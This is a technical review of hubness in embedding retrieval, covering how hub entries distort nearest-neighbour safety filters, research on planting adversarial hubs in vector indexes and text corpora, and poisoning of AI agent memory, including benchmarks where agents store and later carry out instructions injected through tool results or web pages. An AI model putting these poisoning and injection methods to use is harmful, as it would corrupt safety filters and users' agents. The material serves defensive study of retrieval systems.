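| Treatment of H | False alarms among 9,700 harmless queries | Harmful queries caught, out of 300 |
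|---|---|---|
| Keep it, labelled harmful | 168 | 256 |
| Delete it | 83 | 251 |
| Relabel it as safe | 74 | 240 |

H is retrieved for a fifth of the harmless queries, and those queries account for 60% of the false alarms. Deleting H halves the false alarms, but the filter then misses five harmful queries that it had caught.

Relabelling H as safe reduces its bad k-occurrences from 1,940 to 60, but all 60 are now harmful queries, and the filter misses 16 more of them than it did at the start. The total falls despite these extra misses because harmless traffic dominates it. This is another reason to count bad occurrences separately for harmless and harmful queries.

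Assuming independence also keeps the estimated damage small. If the filter always retrieved the same two harmful examples with H, it would flag all 1,940 harmless queries.

### Antihubs as blind spots

Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 entries appear in none of the 10,000 lists. With an average of 50 places per entry, this cannot be due to chance, so they are true antihubs. The operator could delete or mislabel all 150 without changing any decision on these queries.

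*CARO* (2026), which proposes a different method of moderation, objects that retrieval-based systems can draw only on the cases in their database. Antihubs further reduce the number of usable cases, because a case cannot inform a decision if the system never retrieves it.

But a harmful example may have a count of zero because the attack it was written for is rare. Radovanović and colleagues point out that antihubs tend to be outliers, and an example of a new kind of harm is probably an outlier too. Tomašev and Mladenić state that mislabelling antihubs makes no difference, but this can hold only until an input retrieves one.

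To tell the two cases apart, the operator can write several reworded versions of each harmful antihub and run them as queries. Suppose that 60 of the 150 antihubs are harmful, and that 45 of these are retrieved for their own reworded versions. The filter can use those 45 when a similar input arrives. The other 15 are blind spots. One of them might have a cosine of 0.70 with a reworded version of itself, while five more general entries have cosines between 0.71 and 0.75. It then ranks sixth and has no vote, so adding it would not change the filter's decision on that query.

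Hubs are only one possible reason for that. Under a plain majority vote with k = 5, the nearest entry has only one vote, so a harmful majority requires two more harmful examples in the list. The operator may have to add at least three examples of a new harm, worded differently enough to cover real variations of it. The thresholds in *CaseLaw* avoid this difficulty because a new case can determine the result alone if it is the only one of the 16 to qualify.

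### Using an entry's record

The filter could also use an entry's retrieval history instead of its label. One method that Tomašev and Mladenić tested divides each entry's vote according to the true labels of the inputs for which it was previously retrieved. H would then give 97% of its vote to "safe", whatever its own label. When the researchers randomly mislabelled 30% of the training examples in each of the 20 data sets, this method had an average accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 65.6% for the weighted vote and 53.4% for the ordinary one.

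The method could be dangerous in a safety filter. If 97% of traffic is harmless, even a good harmful example may have been retrieved mostly for harmless inputs, so its vote would count largely towards "safe". In the collection of seven categories, the method reduced recall from 57% to 43% for the category with 17% of the images. The filter needs to compare each entry's record with the base rate of harmful traffic. If that rate is only 3%, an entry is strong evidence of harm when a quarter of its retrievals are for harmful inputs.

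A Bayesian method comes closer to this. It estimates how likely each entry is to appear for each category, and it had the best average F1 on the five uneven collections, 0.57 compared with 0.43 for the ordinary vote.

### Whether a language model or balanced retrieval helps

A language model can in principle recognise that an example about an old man is irrelevant to a prompt about a clock tower. Chen and colleagues tested how far their model depended on the labels by swapping every label in the library and removing the explanations. The model's verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training.

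So a judging model may protect fairly well against missing harmful content when the retrieved examples are wrongly labelled safe, but offer little protection against false alarms when they are wrongly labelled harmful. The test was harsher than a single bad hub would be, because all four examples had the wrong label. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) likewise found that language models often give answers that match the labels of the retrieved examples.

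The same asymmetry might explain a weakness that Lu and colleagues found in Class-RAG when they compared it with their own system. The new exemptions in their policy moved posts to lower risk levels, and Class-RAG's average recall fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. A model that resists changing "unsafe" to "safe" would have trouble with this kind of update. It is unclear, though, whether they updated Class-RAG's library with the new labels.

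Retrieving equal numbers of examples from a safe and an unsafe library prevents a hub labelled safe from pushing out a harmful example, or the reverse. Each library still has its own hubs and antihubs, and with only two places per library, examples face more competition to be retrieved. A vote on the retrieved labels would always tie two to two, so this design needs a judging model or a comparison of distances.

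Balanced retrieval also puts two harmful examples beside every harmless prompt. In the worked example, the 9,700 harmless queries retrieve about 6,600 harmful examples under ordinary top-5 retrieval. With two examples from each library, they would retrieve 19,400, and entries like H, which lie closest to everyday messages, would probably account for a large share. Chen and colleagues did not compare balanced with ordinary retrieval, so it is unknown whether the benefit outweighs this drawback.

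Majumdar and colleagues provide some evidence that nearby harmful examples can mislead even recent models. They showed several models ten moderated posts for each type of harm, and ten safe posts. When the moderated posts were the ones nearest to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude", and performed much worse than with typical examples of each harm. With typical examples, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, almost the same as the 0.60 it reached with the full written policy.

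The typical examples were the posts closest to the average embedding for each label, and the models saw the same ones for every input, so they were in effect hubs by design. They worked better than examples chosen for their similarity to the input, which complicates the case against hubs. The comparison is imperfect, however, because harmful examples greatly outnumbered safe ones.

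## Hubs placed in an index on purpose

An adversarial hub is an item designed to make a search system return it for many queries to which it is irrelevant. Anyone who can add items to an index can attempt this, including a seller who lists a product, a user who uploads a picture or a member of the public who reports a harmful message to a safety team. Natural hubs appear in many results because they happen to occupy a central position in the embedding space, and an attacker can aim for that position deliberately.

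### Why one item can reach so many queries

Real items rarely lie very close to the centre. Among 10,000 normally distributed points in 100 dimensions, even the most central one is usually about 7.5 from the mean. In the earlier worked example, a point at 7.86 appeared in about 160 top-5 lists. A planted item does not have to come from the same distribution as the others, so it could lie at the mean itself. It would then be about 10 from a typical query, closer than that query's fifth-nearest natural neighbour at 11.3, so it would appear in practically every top-5 list.

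Cosine similarity gives a similar result. For embeddings of length 1, an item x has an average cosine of x · c with the queries, where c is the queries' centroid. This average is highest when x points in the same direction as c, and it then equals the length of c. In the earlier illustration of anisotropy, c had a length of 0.7, so a single item could have an average cosine of 0.70 with the queries, while two random queries had an average cosine of 0.49.

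Anisotropic models should therefore be easier to attack, because their queries point in similar directions and c is long. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) planted passages in text search systems and found this pattern among models that rank by cosine. They treat it as a correlation and leave its cause to later work.

A planted item that is fairly close to every query ranks first only when it is closer to the query than the best natural match. How often this happens depends on how close genuine matches usually are to their queries.

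### One altered image and 25,000 captions

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), by Zhang, Suya and colleagues at Cornell Tech and the University of Tennessee, describes searches of 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO collection using 25,000 captions, five for each photograph. The embeddings came from ImageBind, a model that places images, text and audio in one space. The team slightly altered an image, changing its embedding but keeping its visible content, and added it to the collection.

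The average photograph ranked first for five captions, the strongest natural hub for 102, and the altered image for 21,136, or about 85% of the captions.

The hub often displaced correct photographs from first place but rarely from the top ten. The share of captions with a correct photograph in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, while the share with one in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because a single hub can fill only one place in each list. The hub would severely disrupt a system that acts on the nearest item alone, but in a system that weighs ten results, the other nine could still outvote it.

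The modality gap explains much of the success. Because captions and photographs occupy different parts of the space, photographs had an average cosine of only 0.311 with their own captions. The altered image averaged 0.392 across the captions, so it was typically closer to a caption than the photograph the caption described. The highest average any item could have reached was 0.454, the length of the captions' centroid.

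A hub has less of an advantage when the query is also an image. In ImageBind, two random images have an average cosine of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for a random image and a random text. Genuine matches between images therefore probably have cosines well above 0.311, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similarity high enough to rank first across media may be too low when the query and the results are in the same medium. They tested this with 200 bird photographs in the index and 5,724 others as queries. Depending on the model, the altered images ranked first for 4% to 20% of queries and in the top ten for 67% to 91%, though ten images are 5% of such a small index.

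### Hubs limited to one topic

An attacker may want to target only one subject. Zhang and colleagues made some hubs for captions that share a word and others for groups of captions with similar meanings. The hubs for a shared word ranked first for 28.6% of their target captions and in the top ten for 61.7%. The hubs for similar meanings ranked first for all of their target captions.

The formula for the average cosine explains the difference. Captions with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so their centroid is long and an item in that direction is close to each of them. Captions that only share a word tend to point in less similar directions, since those that mention a car may describe a traffic jam, a race or a toy.

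Topic-limited hubs are harder to notice because most queries should never return them. A score correction that stopped the general hub from ranking first was also largely ineffective against them. However, only the hubs for a shared word were inconspicuous, reaching the top ten for 0.7% of other captions. The hubs for similar meanings ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated captions (roughly 2,150), about 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

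### How much the attacker must know

The 85% result assumes an attacker who knows the embedding model and has a sample of real queries. A sample of 100 captions was enough, because an average becomes stable with few examples. Knowing the model matters much more than having a large sample. The table shows how often the altered image ranked first for MS COCO captions under three assumptions.

| Model under attack | Attacker has the model | Attacker has only other models | Attacker can only submit inputs to the model |
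|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

ImageBind builds on the image encoder of OpenCLIP-ViT, so an attacker who has one of these models can attack the other. No model in the test was as closely related to AudioCLIP or OpenCLIP-RN50, and hubs made with other models almost never ranked first for them. Keeping a model private therefore seems to offer considerable protection if no public model is closely related to it. But Zhang and colleagues argue that most deployed systems use one of a fairly small number of encoders, so an attacker could guess which one.

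They also attacked an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company, without access to its exact model. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. This index again held only 200 photographs, so a random image would reach the top five for about 2.5% of queries.

The attack is also weaker when the attacker knows little about the queries. The altered image ranked first for 35.8% of MS COCO captions when the attacker's sample came from descriptions of videos, 10.6% when it came from descriptions of sounds, and 4.8% when it came from a collection about birds.

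### The empty region around a centroid

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, examined a more powerful attacker, who can write embeddings directly into an index. They measured the distance from stored embeddings to their centroid and found almost none near it. Individual clusters also had almost no embeddings near their own centroids.

The region around the mean can be close to most of the data even though it is empty. In the thin shell described earlier, points drawn from a standard normal distribution lie about √d from the mean but about √(2d) from one another, so the mean is about 30% closer to a typical point than another random point is. No natural items occupy this region, so none are as close to most of the data as an item placed there.

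Li and colleagues prove a theorem about when the centroid beats every stored item. Suppose that n stored embeddings are independent draws from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and let c be their centroid. The theorem uses three measures of spread:

- m₁ = tr(Σ) is the total variance.
- m₂ = tr(Σ²) is larger, for the same total, when a few directions hold most of the variance.
- L is the variance in the single most variable direction.

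Choose a failure probability δ, and let t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). The condition is

2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁)

If it holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a given stored embedding is closer to c than to any other stored embedding.

The left side is a likely lower bound on the squared distances from a stored embedding to all the others, and the right side is a likely upper bound on its squared distance to the centroid. The average squared distance is 2m₁ between two stored embeddings and (1 − 1/n)m₁, about half as much, between a stored embedding and the centroid. The other terms allow for random variation around these averages.

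The data must vary in enough directions for its size, which means that m₁²/m₂, a measure of the effective number of dimensions, must be large compared with ln(n/δ). No single direction may dominate, so m₁/L must also be large compared with ln(1/δ).

Because of the logarithm, adding data does little to protect an index. If the variance is equal in all directions and δ is 5%, the condition requires about 350 dimensions for 10,000 embeddings and about 440 for a million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The 100-dimensional example doesn't meet it, but an item at the mean would still appear in practically every list. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the centroid was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions but often was in 100 or more.

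The theorem covers only stored embeddings, Euclidean distance and normally distributed data, but an attacker cares about queries, so the researchers also tested real embeddings. New queries behaved much like stored items, and the effect also appeared under cosine similarity. But a single centre lost its advantage as the collection grew to 100,000 documents. When they divided the collection into clusters of about 100, the centre of a cluster was the nearest neighbour in at least 74% of cases under cosine similarity, whatever the size of the collection.

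### Results with 1% of vectors added

The attack showed the same difference. With 1% extra vectors near one global centre, malicious items appeared in about 30% of top-10 results. Spreading the same number over many cluster centres worked much better. The table gives, for exact search, the share of queries with at least one malicious item in the top ten and, in brackets, the share of all top-10 places that malicious items filled.

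| Collection | Contriever | BGE | GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93% (77%) | 94% (73%) | 90% (68%) |
| Natural Questions | 73% (53%) | 80% (58%) | 70% (47%) |
| MS MARCO | 72% (55%) | 46% (30%) | 48% (31%) |

Contriever, BGE and GTE are text embedding models. HotpotQA and Natural Questions are collections of questions with passages from Wikipedia. Approximate search gave similar results, and the share of affected queries ranged from 46% to 95% across all combinations of data, model and index.

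When a ten-item list contained any malicious items, it contained six to eight on average. This makes the attack more dangerous than a single altered image, because the hubs appear together and can decide a majority vote.

However, one per cent is about 26,000 vectors for Natural Questions and 88,000 for MS MARCO, which a database operator might well notice. With 0.1%, malicious items filled 41% of the places on HotpotQA, 17% on Natural Questions and 15% on MS MARCO. The accompanying text gives different figures for HotpotQA, but the 41% comes from the table that agrees with the main results.

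Li and colleagues also attacked a collection of 138 million documents, using Contriever. At least one malicious item reached the top ten for 75.6% of queries, slightly more than on the smaller MS MARCO collection. This is good evidence that a large collection alone does not prevent the attack. However, Contriever was by far the most vulnerable of the three models on MS MARCO, so the result may not hold for other models.

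The planted items also lowered the F1 score of a question-answering system's answers from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on 2WikiMQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue. A second model that reordered the retrieved passages did not solve the problem, even when it had more passages to choose from.

### Where the attack failed

In another version, the attacker cannot see the stored embeddings but knows the model and has questions from other public collections. This attacker filled more than 30% of the top-10 places on ten of 14 collections and 98.3% on one about climate claims. On several collections, the attack worked better with these public questions than with the stored embeddings. This can happen because an item's average similarity to the queries depends on their centroid, and questions from elsewhere can resemble the real queries more than the stored documents do.

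The version had little effect on SCIDOCS, Quora, TREC-COVID and ArguAna, where the average similarity between queries and documents was high (0.594 to 0.949). Quora, for example, matches questions with other questions. A hub near the centre cannot rank above a very close natural match. Li and colleagues also found that, within collections, malicious items filled fewer places in the results for queries with close neighbours.

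Older kinds of embeddings were also less vulnerable. In three collections of image and other embeddings, with 96 to 128 dimensions per embedding, malicious items reached the top ten for 18% to 41% of queries.

### Attackers who can submit only text or images

An attacker who writes vectors directly can pair them with any text. The attacker needs write access to the database or an indirect route, such as a public data set that people download with its embeddings already calculated. Li and colleagues added malicious vectors to three such data sets, and at least one of these vectors appeared in the top ten results for 94% to 99% of queries.

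If a system calculates its own embeddings from submitted content, an outsider cannot supply an embedding directly and must find a text or image whose embedding lies in the right place. Images are easier to use because their pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts. The smallest change to a text replaces a whole token, which may move the embedding too far or in the wrong direction.

Results varied widely between models in early tests on text. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues found that one planted passage reached the top 20 for 84% of Natural Questions queries under Contriever, but for at most 1% under four other models. With 500 planted passages, every model returned at least one for at least half of the queries. Passages made for one model rarely worked on another, and a keyword search system never returned any of them.

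Ben-Tov and Sharif used a stronger method on nine models and the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Against queries on all subjects, a single passage never reached the top ten, and 100 passages reached it for 5% to 20% of queries under most models. Targeting a single subject was much easier, and ten passages about a subject such as Harry Potter reached the top ten for more than half of new queries on that subject under six of the nine models.

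They also calculated how successful ideally placed embeddings would be if they didn't have to come from text. On single topics, the real passages achieved most of that success. Having to write text therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than covering many subjects with few items. The results of Li and colleagues therefore also look better partly because their attacker added about 900 times as many items to MS MARCO.

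Systems that rank by the raw dot product are also vulnerable to planted items with very long embeddings, because a longer embedding scores higher for every query it points even roughly towards. Ben-Tov and Sharif found models that use the dot product more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity.

Their most realistic test used a chat application that answers questions from uploaded documents. They hid ten passages hostile to Harry Potter among the seven novels and asked 20 questions about the character. The passages reached the top three results for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers became negative. Without the added wording, the same hostile text reached the top three for 5% of the questions and changed no answers.

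### What outside reports could do to an example library

A safety team that adds examples from outside reports to its index gives strangers some influence over what its filter retrieves. No study seems to have planted hubs in such a filter, so the effects on false alarms and missed content are inferred from search systems.

The closest measured case is a policy library in a military simulation. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, 2026) tested a system that retrieves the three rules nearest to an operator's command and gives them to a language model that directs drones and robots. They added one text rule to a library of 60, and it appeared in the top three for 17 of 20 commands, whereas an average rule would appear for about one. When they planted five rules, those rules filled an average of 2.65 of the three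 places.

This shows that text alone can produce a hub in a small library, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Nearly all the commands concerned guarding gates, so their embeddings were close together, and the attacker knew the embedding model. Solanki and colleagues do not report how often the most common genuine rule appeared. They also counted a mission as a failure whenever the system retrieved a planted rule, without checking whether the robots did anything different.

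In a filter that flags any message close enough to a harmful example, the length of the innocent messages' centroid limits the damage a single entry can do. In the earlier invented example, the threshold is 0.70 and similarities have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the centroid has a length of 0.60, the most central possible entry would have an average cosine of 0.60 with innocent messages and would flag about 10.6% of them, compared with 0.9% for all 1,000 original entries together. If the length is 0.45, the most central entry would flag no more innocent messages than one of the ten generic entries already in the example.

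A planted entry, like a generic one, could make this kind of filter miss attacks only if the false alarms led the operator to raise the threshold.

A filter that takes a vote can block harmless queries or let harmful ones through. The table uses the assumptions from the earlier example with k = 5, where each ordinary place in the list has a 10% chance of holding a harmful example if the query is harmless and a 70% chance if it is harmful. It also assumes the worst case, in which the planted entries appear in every list.

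| Planted entries in each list | Harmless queries flagged, if the entries carry the label "harmful" | Harmful queries caught, if the entries carry the label "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 65% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |

One planted entry does limited damage, but three are enough to determine every vote. So an attacker would want several entries that appear together in search results, as the vectors in the cluster centres did.

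False alarms seem the more likely result. People mostly report content they consider harmful, so planted entries would tend to be labeled harmful. Most innocent messages also have no close match in a library of attacks, so few other examples would outrank a planted entry. A real attack that resembles a stored example is more like a Quora question, for which the genuine match ranks above the hub.

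A filter that retrieves a fixed number of examples from each class could still miss true matches. If it shows a language model only the two nearest harmful examples, two planted ones could displace both relevant ones, even if the planted ones are correctly labelled as harmful. If the team accepts appeals against its decisions, an attacker could also try to use them to add entries labelled "safe".

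The danger extends beyond nearest-neighbour filters. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) caused mass false alarms in a trained safety classifier by tampering with outside reports of attacks.

Reading each report before adding it to the index would not necessarily stop a planted hub. An altered image can look ordinary, and a text can describe a real harm and carry the correct label but still have an embedding far too close to those of everyday messages. A reviewer would see nothing wrong with either unless the team also checked which messages retrieve it.

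## Hubs in the memory of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, calendars and payment systems. Many agents have a long-term memory, an index that they add to after almost every task, usually without a person reading the new entries. If that index has hubs, the agent may keep retrieving a few generic notes and miss the ones that record a user's allergy or spending limit.

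### How an agent stores and retrieves memories

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it starts each session without the text of earlier ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy as a cycle in which the agent retrieves memories, does the task and then writes new memories.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) list three kinds of content that agents store: facts about the user or the surroundings, records of past tasks and their results, and procedures for reuse. An agent may save something because a message tells it to, because its standing instructions tell it to keep relevant information, or because a conversation has grown too long and needs a summary. It may also turn a finished task into a procedure.

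An embedding model then converts each entry into an embedding. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gives a common scoring rule for a request q and a memory m:

score(q, m) = w × cos(q, m)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, represents the memory's importance, and the simplest systems set it to 1 for every memory. The system copies the top-scoring memories into the context window next to the request. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes systems that also favour recent memories.

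These weights could create hubs by themselves. A high w raises an entry's score for every request it is at all similar to, just as an embedding with a very large norm does in systems that rank by the raw dot product. A bonus for recent entries would have a similar effect while they are new.

### A short example

Suppose that an assistant retrieves the three memories most similar to each request. The table gives invented cosines for six memories and four requests.

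| Memory | Macaron recipe | Order printer ink | Plan a weekend trip | "What am I allergic to?" | N_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes step-by-step instructions | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Likes a short list of options | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Often wants help with everyday tasks | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 3 |
| Bakes on Sundays | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Is allergic to tree nuts | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 1 |
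| Must approve spending over $50 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0 |

The three generic notes fill ten of the twelve places. The spending limit ranks fourth for the ink order, so the agent could spend $90 without asking. The allergy ranks fifth for the recipe, even though macarons contain almond flour. The agent still answers correctly when the user asks about allergies, which makes the problem hard to notice.

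Deleting the generic notes would let the agent retrieve the allergy note for the recipe request and the spending limit for the ink request. In a larger memory, that might not be enough. If the user had also discussed five other baking projects, each with a cosine of 0.5 to the macaron request, those notes would keep the allergy note out of the results. This is crowding, in which many items on a similar subject surround the query. The baking notes would not be hubs, because they would appear only for baking requests.

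Access to agent memories can be uneven. Song and Cai (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, found that the top 10% of memories received 43.8% of accesses when a language model moved through a simulated world, and 47.7% when the moves were random. Since random movement produced at least as much concentration, the meaning of the memories was probably not the main cause. Also, their basic count is the number of visits to each state of the simulated world, which is different from a k-occurrence.

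### When a stored fact does not come up

In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested for failures like the one with the macarons. Each of their 125 tasks pairs a personal fact with a request whose correct answer depends on it. They placed the fact in the middle of a long series of conversations and made the request 38 sessions later.

Six memory systems recalled facts up to 100% of the time when asked directly, but applied them to at most 14.4% of indirect requests. The same language model succeeded on 84.0% of the indirect requests when it had the fact in its context. The memory systems put the fact in the context for only 0.8% to 12.0% of them.

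This shows how much can go wrong when a memory isn't retrieved, but it is not evidence of hubs. The researchers had discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact was an obvious match for the request. In the remaining tasks, the fact was no closer to the request than unrelated memories. With 500 memories and ten places in each list, a memory with no advantage in similarity would appear in only about 2% of the lists even if all memories were retrieved equally often, so removing every hub would barely help.

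### The crowded embedding space

Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, analysed how a rare item becomes harder to find as similar but irrelevant items accumulate. They had in mind agents that serve many users from one index. For a system that returns only the nearest document, they estimate the chance of retrieving the right one as

P(success) ≈ exp(−λV)

λ is the number of documents per unit of volume near the query, and V is the volume of a ball around the query that just reaches the right document. So λV is the expected number of other documents closer to the query. The formula treats the number of closer documents as a Poisson variable and gives the chance that it is zero. Retrieval succeeds 37% of the time when one closer document is expected, and 14% of the time when two are expected.

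If the system returns L documents, it finds the right one when fewer than L competitors are closer. Suppose that each competing document has a probability I of falling inside the ball. The critical number of competing documents is then

N_c = L / I

At this point, the expected number of closer competitors equals the number of places. The table shows the chance of success around this threshold under the Poisson model.

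| Places (L) | Half of N_c | At N_c | Twice N_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 89% | 44% | 3% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 47% | 0.02% |

More places raise the threshold but also make the drop around it steeper. An agent with 20 places could work well for months and then lose a memory fairly suddenly as similar entries build up.

Ashrafi and Roth tested the idea on real data by keeping a small group of items fixed and gradually adding similar ones. When they had added only a few, a correct item almost always ranked first.

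| Rare items | Competing items at the end | Queries with a correct item ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs of duplicate Quora questions | About 200,000 other questions | Under 60% |
| 50 otter photographs | About 12,000 photographs of other mammals | Under 30% |
| 50 film noir plots | About 2,000 action, thriller and crime plots | Under 20% |
| 100 posts about Mac hardware | 15,000 posts on other subjects | About 20% |

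They call these declines a catastrophic collapse, which seems too strong for the Quora result. Under their formula, 60% success with 200,000 competitors implies about 94% with 25,000, where they say the collapse begins, so the decline is steady.

The formula assumes that each query has one right document and that nearby documents are randomly scattered. For the general analysis, Ashrafi and Roth also assume that documents are denser around what users ask about more often. They argue that collapse would happen sooner with real data because it is clustered, and in a simulation the threshold fell from about 200,000 documents to 5,000 when the data was clustered. But the clustered version also made each document, on average, 72 times more likely to be closer to the query than the right document, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of clustering.

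Ashrafi and Roth describe dense majority regions as hubs and the documents they crowd out as antihubs. The antihub comparison is reasonable, since a document that is always crowded out is never retrieved. But the dense regions are not hubs in the strict sense, so the analysis is about crowding. Thousands of crime plots could each displace a film noir plot for one or two queries, and none would have an unusual k-occurrence. By Ashrafi and Roth's formula, a document in a dense region is also less likely to be the nearest one to any given query, whereas a hub is more likely to be near many queries.

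Deleting or penalising the few most retrieved memories can help against hubs, but crowding would continue because the next similar memory would be retrieved in their place.

The kind of entry in an agent's memory may matter more than the number of entries. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) added memories to 50 travel-planning scenarios in which the agent retrieved three memories at a time. Harmless additions had little effect. Repeated records of an old preference, or conflicting entries about the same detail, often stopped the agent from adopting a valid update. Sometimes the agent didn't retrieve the update, and sometimes it did but followed another memory.

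### Whether hubs predict failure

In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) looked for warning signs in 805 saved copies of agent memories from 13 memory methods. Their measures included the similarity between entries, how unevenly test queries retrieved them and the share of links held by the top hubs. None of these reliably changed before the agent's accuracy began to fall.

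The main test was weak because no measure had more than 18 series in which both changes could be dated. In a second analysis, the distance between entries and their nearest neighbours shrank about 50 writes before the first checkpoint after peak accuracy. Counting the stored entries gave the same warning.

This is evidence against using hubness as a warning sign of general decline. Hubs could still be harmful. Any that were present from the start would produce no change to detect, and average accuracy could stay stable while the agent misses one important fact, such as a user's allergy.

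### An attack through the hubs of a memory

The most direct study of hubs in agent memory is *Hub-based memory poisoning* (Root, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth. Root investigated whether an attacker could damage an agent's answers without knowing what users would ask. Root assumed that the attacker knew the conversations already in memory, the type of memory system and how it retrieves entries.

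Root looked for regions of the embedding space where many unrelated questions retrieve memories, and selected stored conversations near those regions. The agent then retrieved these conversations for many different later questions, and they displaced relevant context. The agent's performance fell on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversation histories.

The finding fits the earlier results on planted hubs and extends them to a memory made of ordinary conversations. However, access to a user's stored conversations gives an attacker a considerable advantage, even if the attacker knows none of the future questions. Root's hubs are also regions rather than single items with high k-occurrences, and a general fall in answer quality does not show how often an agent would miss a safety rule.

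### What broader attack benchmarks found

Two larger benchmarks compare memory designs under attack, but neither isolates hubness. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases in which an attacker tries to plant a false memory through a web page, email or other outside source. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model.

The attacks wrote a false memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. When the write succeeded, the memory influenced a later session 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

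HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its persistent memory into every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search. The high rate for HERMES therefore cannot be due to hubs, because a memory that is always loaded doesn't need to rank in the top k. The follow-up requests were also on the same subject as the false memory, so the test did not measure whether that memory would appear for unrelated requests.

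Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems using 155 task sequences. They added an attacker's instruction to one tool result and tracked it through later sessions. The first three results columns come from sequences within one area of work, such as banking. The last column comes from mixed tasks that followed about 50 sessions of harmless conversation.

| Memory system | Stored at least part of the attack | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks on which the agent carried it out | Later sessions that retrieved it after a long history |
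|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 21% | 38% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 98% | 86% | 20% | 44% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 99% | 65% | 15% | 8% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 8% | 19% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 98% | 33% | 8% | 5% |

What a system returns seems to matter as much as what it stores. Graphiti stored the attack text almost every time, but its search returns short facts about relations, which can omit that text. A-MEM searches whole session notes, so it returns the attack text along with them.

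A retrieval rate of 90% could have causes other than hubness. The sequences averaged only about nine sessions, and if a memory held nine entries and returned five, each would appear 56% of the time by chance. The instruction was also relevant to many of the tasks. Identifying a hub would require comparing the attack entry's retrieval count with those of the harmless entries, but the benchmark's measures cover only the attack.

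When an agent acts on a planted instruction, it may write the instruction into memory again, creating near-duplicates that can fill several places in the retrieval results at once. In A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved the attack retrieved at least one of these later copies.

### Keeping critical facts outside retrieval

The surest way to stop hubs from displacing a fact is to keep the fact permanently in the context. Li, Du and colleagues tried this with a single text file of at most 200 lines, which a language model rewrote after each session. With this file, the agent applied the personal fact in 68.8% of indirect requests, compared with 16.0% for the best retrieval method. The file differed from the other systems in other ways besides always being in the context, but the gap is large enough to make this the best-supported design choice discussed here.

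A permanent profile helps only if it contains the right facts. MemoryOS, one of the six systems tested, already had one but reached only 14.4%. Facts can also disappear when a system compresses its context. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026), recall of an allergy fell from 97% to 1% or less after compression. *Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models* (2025) addresses this by identifying critical constraints and keeping them in full. Its method did much better on a peanut-allergy test that all three comparison methods failed in every run.

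The results for HERMES show the danger of this design, since a false entry in permanent memory affects every session. It would be sensible to let only the user or operator write to that memory. The payment tool could enforce a spending limit by refusing larger purchases, so that the limit would not depend on the agent's memory.

### Separate stores and filters

An agent could also keep safety constraints in a separate store and reserve places for them among the retrieved memories. In the worked example, one reserved place would be enough to retrieve the allergy for the macaron recipe and the spending limit for the ink. Each store could still develop its own hubs, but generic notes about the user's preferences could no longer displace a constraint. Ashrafi and Roth recommend a similar approach, filtering by category before the similarity search, but they did not test it.

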